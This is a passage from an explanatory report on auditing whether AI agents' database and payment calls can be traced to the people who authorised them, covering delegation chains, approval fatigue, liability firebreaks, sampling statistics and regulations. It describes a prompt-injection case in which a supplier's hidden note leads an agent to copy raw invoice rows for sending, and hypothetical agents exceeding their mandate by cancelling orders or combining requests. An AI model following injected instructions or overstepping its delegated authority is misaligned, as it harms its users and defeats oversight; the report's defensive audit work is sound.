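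*AttriGuard* (2026) describes a more careful check, which tests whether the call would still make sense for the user's task if outside content could supply facts but not instructions. On the matched cases, Ahad and colleagues found that this guardrail blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They built the cases to be hard to tell apart, so the rates won't carry over to everyday work. Still, an auditor shouldn't treat a guardrail's alert, or the lack of one, as proof of whether Ana authorised a call.

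Comparing the call with the request is simpler than working out why the agent made the call. If Ana named payment 88213 and the UPDATE changed 88197, she didn't ask for that change. If she gave only the invoice number, the auditor needs a record of where the payment number came from and the exact version of the file the agent read, because the supplier may have replaced it.

Payment systems can make this comparison before they transfer the money. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses a hash to tie the user's signed authorisation to the contents of the transaction. If the payee changes, the transaction should no longer match the authorisation. This protects Ana only if she sees the final details before she signs.

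### A scheduled agent whose author has left

A finance director tells an agent in January to match invoices every night, then leaves the company in June. In November, the agent voids a payment it takes for a duplicate. If an auditor finds out who set up the schedule, the trace resolves to the director, who has never heard of the payment.

*Artificial Id* (2026) argues that standing permission of this kind weakens the link between a person and an action, because it limits what the agent may do but does not specify each task. Holding the director's credential is therefore not enough evidence that the director authorised a particular action. The record should also identify the agent that started the action, the grant it relied on, the tool it used and what changed as a result.

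Dividing actions into those the user asked for and those they didn't is too coarse for such cases. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent program OpenClaw, sorts actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent initiated itself, and those nobody can classify. OpenClaw keeps a separate history of scheduled runs, so an investigator can identify actions with no user message just before them. The November correction falls somewhere between the second and third categories, because the director ordered the matching but the agent decided that this payment was a duplicate.

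The agent's reasons may be impossible to recover. According to the same study, OpenClaw doesn't store the exact context that the model received, and some model providers release only summaries of the model's reasoning. The same input can also produce different decisions, so even a complete reconstruction might not give a single explanation.

The director's authority may have lapsed too. Whether an instruction outlives its author's employment depends on company policy and can't be determined from the trace. Microsoft's Entra system requires every agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent's purpose. When a sponsor leaves, their agents pass automatically to their manager, but nobody is notified unless the company has set up a notice, according to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*. The agents keep their permissions,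 and the manager may not know that they exist.

Older kinds of automation can be safer in this one respect. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* warns that a scheduled workflow may fail if it relies on connections tied to the account of someone who has left. The failure is inconvenient, but somebody is likely to notice it.

For the November correction, the auditor would want to know who wrote the schedule, what its limits were, every later edit and when someone last confirmed it. If an administrator raised the agent's spending limit in August, the director is the wrong person to ask about a large correction in November. An expiry date would also help, because someone would have to renew the job every few months, leaving a record each time.

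### Two requests in one action

Suppose Ana asks the agent to void payment 88213 and Ben asks it to void 88190. The sub-agent saves a step by combining them, and presents Ana's token:

```
UPDATE payments SET status='void'
WHERE payment_id IN (88213, 88190)
```

The call used Ana's permissions. She is the right person to ask about 88213, but she may know nothing about 88190.

An agent can also combine requests into something that nobody asked for. If Ana wants a supplier to refund a duplicate payment and Ben wants that supplier's next invoice paid, the agent might offset one against the other and send the supplier nothing. Both requests led to that decision, but neither person made it. An accountant might well approve of the result, but the supplier may see it as a missed payment.

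*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that affect people besides their user, separates three questions: whom the assistant is acting for, whether an instruction or approval is valid for that person, and whether the action goes beyond what that person authorised. It lists conflicts between principals as one of the problems for future work.

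The easiest safeguard is to limit each call to one person's request, though this requires more calls. If the company lets the agent combine requests, the log should link each changed row to its own request, so that 88213 leads to Ana's message and 88190 to Ben's. Those links wouldn't show that either person authorised the offset, because neither message mentions it. The agent would have to show both Ana and Ben the combined result and record their answers.

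### An agent that hires another agent

Suppose the supplier won't return the money, and the expense agent hires an outside recovery agent with the instruction "recover the overpayment". The recovery agent cancels the company's open orders with the supplier to put pressure on it. Ana only wanted the overpayment back, but the cancellations may leave the factory without parts.

*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) uses the term "authority laundering" for a chain in which every step is permissible on its own but the combination departs from what the principal wanted. The expense agent was allowed to hire help and the recovery agent was allowed to manage orders, but nobody compared the whole plan with Ana's request.

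*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, explains why an instruction can pass through several agents unchallenged. People who accept an authority have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without thinking critically about them. Current AI systems have a wide one, since they tend to comply with anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. A small misunderstanding can then travel from agent to agent down a long chain. The paper calls for agents to recognise when a permissible request is ambiguous and to question it or ask a person.

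The auditor needs the wording and limits of each hand-over, as well as the agents' names, to find where the plan departed from Ana's request. If the expense agent's instruction to the recovery agent was "Recover this payment and change nothing else", the fault would lie with the recovery agent. If it was "Do whatever is necessary", much of the fault would lie with the expense agent or whoever configured it.

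The auditor also has to check who wrote those words. The forensic study found that in OpenClaw, a parent agent's instructions can appear in the sub-agent's transcript under the label "user". Someone who read only that transcript could mistake the agent's wording for Ana's.

### Approvals given out of habit

The company may not settle the question of intent by making Ana approve every call. In their NIST post, Fisher and Galluzzo warn of consent fatigue, in which people whose agents ask too often learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. This undermines the accountability the approvals were supposed to provide.

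Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests to run a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. Most of the actions were probably safe, so the 97% alone doesn't show that users approved carelessly. For a more direct, controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

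Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than Ana would, because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that the hundredth approval is weaker evidence than the first. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

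The log may show an approval for a call that nobody was asked about. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. If a call ran under such a setting, Ana permitted it only in the sense that she once changed the setting.

Other prompts don't give people enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that didn't show what a command would do contributed to 31. For instance, approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` permits whatever code the script contains.

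Better permission prompts help up to a point. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) use an invoice case much like Ana's. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and the prompt doesn't show what the file contains.

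Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's stated limits. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next step | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
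| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The gap between the last two rows could be chance, but the improvement over the short description is large. Decisions also took twice as long, which would be hard to sustain over hundreds of prompts. Even with every relevant fact on the screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

An auditor using Ana's approval as evidence of intent should ask for the exact prompt she saw, how long she took to answer it, how many other prompts she had answered that day and how often she refused. If she approved 300 out of 300 prompts in two seconds each, her approval shows little more than that she was present. Approval of a plan may be better evidence, since people do reject plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope before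 they start. It also found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so there may often be no approval record to examine.

### Should every call end at one named person?

The argument for a named person is mostly practical. When an agent is voiding the wrong payments, somebody has to be able to stop it, and somebody has to explain afterwards why it had the power to void them. If a whole department is responsible, each member can assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a design for agent identity in which every agent has a human owner who is responsible for it, and any permission the owner delegates is temporary and can be withdrawn early.

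Official guidance is less strict about how many people can be responsible for an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, states that humans remain accountable but acknowledges that they can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. The law firm CMS notes in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* that the framework would accept either a human user or a department as an agent's supervisor. Microsoft also allows a group to act as sponsor.

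The person at the end of the trace may have had the least control over what happened. Ana didn't choose the language model, write the sub-agent's instructions or decide that it could change the payments table without a second check. A developer, Ana's employer and perhaps a supplier made those choices. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person without meaningful control is in the chain only to absorb liability, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. They also doubt that it is reasonable to expect a user to audit an agent several steps removed.

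According to *AI Identity*, no jurisdiction yet has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and the EU AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. General rules on contracts and negligence still apply, but they don't make someone liable just because their name is in an audit log.

Both sides have a point, because they have different jobs in mind. A company needs a named person who can withdraw an agent's authority and answer questions about it, and it can appoint one without deciding in advance who will bear the blame. Microsoft already divides the work between a sponsor, who answers for the agent's purpose and can disable it, and an optional owner, who manages its settings and credentials. For the UPDATE, the sponsor might be the head of finance and the owner an IT administrator, rather than Ana. The log should keep all three names under separate labels.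 An investigator who sees only Ana's name will start with her because she is the easiest to find.

### Accept liability or ask again

Tomašev and colleagues make a specific proposal for long chains, where the distance between the person's intent and the final action can create an "accountability vacuum". They would set contractual stopping points, which they call liability firebreaks. On reaching one, an agent must do one of two things:

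- accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user against the failures of other agents; or
- stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority.

Suppose there is a firebreak before the recovery agent may cancel any orders. If the agent accepts liability, Ana's company can claim its losses from the party responsible for the agent without working out which later agent made the mistake. If the agent stops instead, Ana is asked whether to cancel the orders and can refuse. If she agrees, the auditor has a new record of her approving this particular action, which is much better evidence of her intent than the instruction "recover the overpayment".

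Agents have no legal personality and can't pay damages, so "the agent accepts liability" has to mean that the firm behind it accepts liability and has enough money or insurance to pay. A small firm might accept liability for losses it could never cover. Asking again has a drawback too, because a firebreak at every hand-over would bring back the stream of prompts that people stop reading. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger and want the checks to depend on the stakes, with stricter firebreaks for actions that can't be undone. At Ana's company, the agent could void an entry in the payments table without asking, since an accountant can restore it, but would have to ask before cancelling an order or sending money out.

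The proposal is a design and reports no test in a working market of agents. It would also still require tracing. Under the proposal, liability would pass back one contract at a time where there is no firebreak, with the company claiming from the firm it hired and that firm claiming from its own subcontractor. Each claim depends on a record of who delegated what to whom, so the proposal calls for an unalterable history of every hand-over, including those that lead to unintended results.

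## Choosing a sample of calls and reporting the result

Ana's UPDATE is only one call. To know how well it can trace its agents' calls, a company needs a result that covers all of them. Tracing 30,000 calls by hand is impractical, so the auditor traces a sample and generalises from it. The conclusions the auditor can draw depend on where the list of calls came from, how the auditor chose the sample and how many traces failed.

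### Which calls the claim covers

Suppose Ana's company has installed the gateway from the database trace, and the auditor wants to know how many of the agents' changes to the payments table can be traced to a person. The population is every such change logged by the database from Monday 9 to Sunday 15 November 2026, a total of 30,000 calls. The auditor should take the list from the database's own log, because the gateway's list would omit any call that bypassed it. Changes that the database failed to log are outside the population, and the auditor needs a forward test to look for them.

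The calls reach the table by three routes:

- **Gateway:** 27,000 calls that began with a request from a member of staff. The gateway checked a token for each one.
- **Scheduled jobs:** 2,700 calls from agents that run at fixed times.
- **Old connector:** 300 calls through an import program that predates the gateway. Several agents use it, and it always logs in as `import_svc`.

Calls on one route use the same login and logs, so they tend to fail for the same reason. The auditor can find the routes by grouping the database log by account and network address. Calls that fit no known route need their own sample.

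Within each route, the auditor numbers the calls and uses a random number generator to choose which to trace. If the auditor writes down the generator's starting value, someone else can draw the same sample later. When the evidence for a chosen call has disappeared, the auditor counts the call as unresolved rather than replacing it with another, because replacing it would remove the failures the auditor is looking for.

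Picking individual calls rather than whole jobs also matters, because the calls within a job would probably resolve or fail together. Tracing all 59 calls in 12 jobs would then give the auditor little more evidence than 12 traces.

### What a sample without failures supports

"Unresolved" here means ambiguous or broken. Misattributed traces need a separate check, described below.

Suppose every trace in the sample resolves. The share of unresolved calls in the population could still be above zero, and the auditor can calculate how far above:

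1. Let *p* be the share of calls that are unresolved. A randomly chosen call then resolves with probability 1 − *p*.
2. If the population is large, *n* randomly chosen calls all resolve with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. Let *α* be the risk of a misleading clean result that the auditor will accept, here 5%. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample has exactly that probability:

```
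(1 − p)^n = α     so     p = 1 − α^(1/n)
```

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same limit for small medical studies in which no patient has a particular side effect.

With 59 resolved traces, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or 4.95%. The auditor can therefore claim "at most 5% unresolved, at 95% confidence". If more than 5% of the calls were unresolved, fewer than one such sample in twenty would contain no unresolved calls. For a limit of 1%, the auditor needs 299 resolved traces (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, rounded up).

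One failure makes the same claim much more expensive:

| Claim at 95% confidence | Traces needed if none is unresolved | Traces needed if one is unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% unresolved | 29 | 46 |
| At most 5% | 59 | 93 |
| At most 2% | 149 | 236 |
| At most 1% | 299 | 473 |

The auditor has to choose the sample size before starting. Suppose an auditor plans to trace 59 calls but, if one of them fails, traces another 34 for a total of 93. If exactly 5% of calls were unresolved, an auditor following this procedure would claim "at most 5%" about 7.5% of the time, because the extra traces give a second chance to pass.

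When a sample contains failures, financial auditors use printed tables to find an upper limit on the failure rate. One is McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from a guide by the AICPA, the US accountants' institute. "Overreliance" means trusting a control that fails too often. For a sample of 300 items, the table gives an upper limit of 1.0% with no failures, 1.6% with one and 2.1% with two.

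### Why each route needs its own sample

An auditor could instead draw 59 calls from all 30,000 at once. About 53 of them would come from the gateway and five from scheduled jobs. The old connector carries 1% of the calls, so the chance that the sample contains none of its calls is 0.99⁵⁹, or 55%.

If 2.8% of all calls are unresolved, as the scorecard below estimates, there is also an 18% chance that a single sample of 59 would contain no failures. The auditor would then correctly claim "at most 5% unresolved" but never find out that one route can't be traced. The auditor would need 299 traces to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one connector call, and a single failure among 299 might look like a stray error.

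Taking separate samples, which auditors call stratification, avoids this. An appendix to Australia's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (AUASB, 2021) covers stratification and value-weighted selection, which gives larger amounts a higher chance of being chosen. Value weighting would suit Ana's company if a few calls moved most of the money.

### The scorecard

The auditor traces 59 calls from each route:

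| Route | Calls | Share of all calls | Unresolved, out of 59 | Rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 27,000 | 90% | 0 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Scheduled jobs | 2,700 | 9% | 12 | 20.3% | 31% |
| Old connector | 300 | 1% | 59 | 100% | 100% |

To estimate the rate for the whole system, the auditor weights each route by its share of the calls:

```
0.90 × 0%  +  0.09 × 20.3%  +  0.01 × 100%  =  2.8%
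```

Of the 177 traces, 71 failed, an unweighted rate of 40%. This rate applies only to the sample, because the connector accounted for a third of the traces but only 1% of the calls.

The 2.8% is the better estimate, but it is less precise than it looks. It includes no unresolved calls from the gateway because the sample of 59 gateway calls contained none, but up to 5% of the gateway's calls could still be unresolved. That would be more than 1,300 calls, compared with the roughly 850 the auditor estimates for the whole system.

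A cautious upper limit for the whole system allows for this. The auditor recalculates the limits for the gateway and the scheduled jobs at 97.5% confidence each, so that the chance of either being wrong is at most 5%. They become 6.06% and 32.8%. Counting every connector call as unresolved, the total is:

```
0.90 × 6.06%  +  0.09 × 32.8%  +  0.01 × 100%  =  9.4%
```

If the auditor had traced 299 gateway calls instead of 59, still without a failure, this limit would drop to about 5.1%. Extra traces are most useful on the gateway because it carries most of the calls. They would add almost nothing on the connector, where the auditor already knows the answer.

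The auditor may report the result for each route, and may report the 2.8% estimate if the 9.4% limit is given with it. "We can trace 97% of our agents' calls" matches the estimate but would be misleading on its own. A reader would probably assume that the missing 3% is scattered at random, when a third of it comes from a single route on which no trace succeeded. The 300 calls on that route might include the largest payments. Somebody who wanted to change a payment without leaving a name would also choose that route, so its share of ordinary traffic is a poor measure of its share of the risk.

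The reasons for the failures are often more useful than the rate. Suppose all 12 unresolved scheduled calls came from two schedules with no recorded creator. The company could fix this in an afternoon by having a current employee review and approve each schedule. The November calls would remain unresolved, but later calls could be traced to the employee who approved the schedule.

### Attribution completeness and chain depth

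*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) pairs attribution completeness with a second measure, attribution chain depth. Both measures start from each action's true responsibility chain, which runs from the program that carried out the action back to the originating principal. For Ana's UPDATE, the chain is the sub-agent, the expense agent and Ana, so its length is three. The auditor recovers as much of the chain as the records allow, starting from the sub-agent.

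Completeness is the share of calls whose recovered chain is as long as the true one. Depth is the average length of the recovered chains. If three calls like Ana's are traced all the way back and a fourth only as far as the sub-agent, completeness is 75% and depth is (3 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 2.5.

Depth is easy to misread because it rises when chains get longer. If every chain has ten links and breaks just before it reaches the person, depth is nine but completeness is zero. If each person's agent makes its calls directly and every trace succeeds, depth is only two but completeness is 100%. Nian and colleagues treat depth as a diagnostic figure and require a minimum only for completeness. They let each company set that minimum and acknowledge that they have no evidence on how to choose it.

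Neither measure detects misattribution in practice, because the formulas compare lengths, and a chain that wrongly ends at Ben is as long as one that ends at Ana. Nian and colleagues define the recovered chain as part of the true one, so an auditor who knew the true chain would cut the recovered one off before Ben's name. But an auditor working from logs doesn't know the true chain, and will count three links out of three as complete. The scorecard has the same weakness. It shows that all 59 gateway traces ended in exactly one name, but not whether those names were right.

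### A check against known answers

Tracing more calls would not solve this. The audit regulator PCAOB distinguishes sampling risk, which comes from an unrepresentative sample, from nonsampling risk, which includes using a test that cannot detect an error. A sample of 299 has less sampling risk than a sample of 59, but the auditor would misread a leftover token the same way each time.

The auditor therefore needs calls for which somebody already knows the authoriser. Suppose six employees, including Ana and Ben, submit 59 test requests through the gateway, in random order and during busy hours. A colleague lists who sent each request. The auditor traces the resulting calls without seeing the list, writes down a name for each, and only then compares the names with the list.

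Suppose all 59 traces resolve, but two lead to the wrong employee, although the ordinary sample had found no errors on this route. In both cases, the sub-agent had reused a token from a colleague's job for the same supplier, and neither request included a payment number, so the records seemed consistent. The estimated misattribution rate is 2 out of 59, or 3.4%, with an upper limit of 10.3% at 95% confidence.

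These rates apply to real traffic only to the extent that the test resembles it. If the six employees had taken turns, or had always given a payment number, the auditor would probably have found no errors. The check should also test each route separately. For scheduled jobs, the company can have known employees create schedules and then see whether the traces lead back to them.

### Which rules require a name

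Whether 2.8% is acceptable depends partly on the rules that apply to the company. Several sets of rules require audit records, but only some require a record to name a person.

**NIST's control catalogue.** SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies and many of their suppliers have to follow. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the controls on logging, with notes on which ones apply to cloud services that federal agencies use. Control AU-3 lists what an audit record has to establish:

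- what happened, when and where
- the source of the event and its outcome
- the identity of any individuals, subjects or other entities associated with it.

Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* quotes NIST's guidance that "user or process identifiers" can supply the identity, so a service account such as `recon_svc` would probably be enough.

Control AU-10, on non-repudiation, is stricter, requiring "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, "or process acting on behalf of an individual", performed an action. The second quoted phrase fits Ana's sub-agent well, but it leaves open whether the evidence must also identify Ana. The more natural reading is that it must, since nobody can prove that a process acted for an individual without knowing who the individual was. FedRAMP applies AU-10 to adding, changing, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data, so it would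 cover the UPDATE. However, while AU-3 appears in all three baselines, AU-10 appears only in Class D, the most demanding. Class D is also the only baseline that requires a single system-wide audit trail, with times that agree to within a set tolerance.

NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to agents through overlays, which are selections of controls tailored to one type of system. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems on 20 October 2026 to follow September's executive order. So far the page has an outline only for predictive AI, dated January 2026, so companies don't yet know whether the agent overlays will settle what AU-10 leaves open.

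*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires the automatic logs of a high-risk system to help identify risks and monitor the system after its release. The logs must name people only when the system is used for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In that case, they must identify the people who verified a match, but not the person who asked for the search.

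*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. This is an interpretation of the law, whose text doesn't mention delegation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July, sets the start dates at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I. A system already in use before its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the high-risk systems intended for their use comply, whether or not the design changes. A private company with an older high-risk agent might therefore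 not be subject to the duty for years.

Once the duties apply, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires a company that uses a high-risk system to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. This rule covers only logs the company controls, so it would not require Ana's employer to obtain the payment company's records.

**Payment-card rules** come closest to the tracing test, and apply if the payments table holds card data. PCI SSC's *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?*, from the council that maintains the card industry's security standard, explains that companies must prevent the use of shared accounts except in exceptional circumstances, so that every action can be attributed to an individual user ID.

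That may not rule out `recon_svc`, although it seems to. Schellman, a firm that assesses companies against the standard, reads Requirement 8.2.2 as applying to service accounts only if a person can log in with them interactively. On this reading, the requirement would not cover `recon_svc` if only the gateway can use it, even though forty people's requests pass through the account.

PCI SSC's *AI Principles* advises companies to give AI systems their own credentials, log their actions and make one person responsible for them. It also recommends logging, where possible, the prompts and reasoning that led to an output. A company could follow this advice by making the head of finance responsible for every call, and still be unable to trace the UPDATE to Ana.

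For a company whose only evidence is the original log line ending in `account=recon_svc`, the rules work out roughly as follows:

| Rule | Is the line enough? | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, AU-3 | Probably | Nothing, if a process identifier is acceptable |
| SP 800-53, AU-10 | Probably not | Proof of whom the process acted for |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | It doesn't fail for lack of a name, if the agent is high-risk | Possibly other events needed to identify risks |
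| PCI DSS, 8.2.2 | No, if people can log in with the account; otherwise the rule may not apply | The individual user |
| PCI SSC's guidance on AI | No, but it isn't binding | A responsible person, who need not be Ana |

A company can therefore meet most of these rules and still fail the tracing test on every call. An auditor who writes "compliant" should name the rule it refers to and report the tracing result separately.

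### A model finding

The auditor's report on Ana's company could read:

Between 9 and 15 November 2026, the payments database logged 30,000 changes by AI agents. The auditor traced 59 randomly chosen changes from each of three routes. On the gateway (27,000 changes), all 59 traces led to exactly one person, so at 95% confidence, at most 5% of changes on this route are unresolved. In a separate gateway test with 59 known requests, two traces led to the wrong person (3.4%, upper limit 10.3%). For scheduled jobs (2,700 changes), 12 of 59 traces did not lead to a person (20%, upper limit 31%), and all 12 came from two schedules with no recorded creator. For the old connector (300 changes), none of the 59 traces led to a person. The company should treat changes on this route as untraceable and move them to the gateway. Across all routes, an estimated 2.8% of changes are unresolved, with an upper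 limit of 9.4%, not counting traces that led to the wrong person. The auditor did not test for changes missing from the database log, and the week did not include a month end.

As the last sentence of the finding suggests, the company should repeat the known-answer check at the end of the month, when requests come much faster and leftover tokens and mixed-up connections are more likely.

After that, the company should retest a route whenever something along it changes, such as the login system, the connection pooler, the log settings or the agent itself. A new version of an agent may start using a tool that bypasses the gateway, giving the company a fourth route that it hasn't sampled. Software can also change unannounced, so a small regular check is worthwhile too, perhaps every three months.

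If only the traffic changes, reweighting the existing traces is enough to update the estimate. For example, if the connector's calls grew from 300 to 1,500 a week and nothing else changed, the estimate for the whole system would rise from 2.8% to 6.6%.

After the company repairs a route, the auditor should draw a new sample of 59 from calls made since the repair. Adding these calls to the old sample would mix two systems. For the connector, even if all 59 new traces were clean, the combined sample would have 59 failures out of 118, which is not the failure rate from either before or after the repair.
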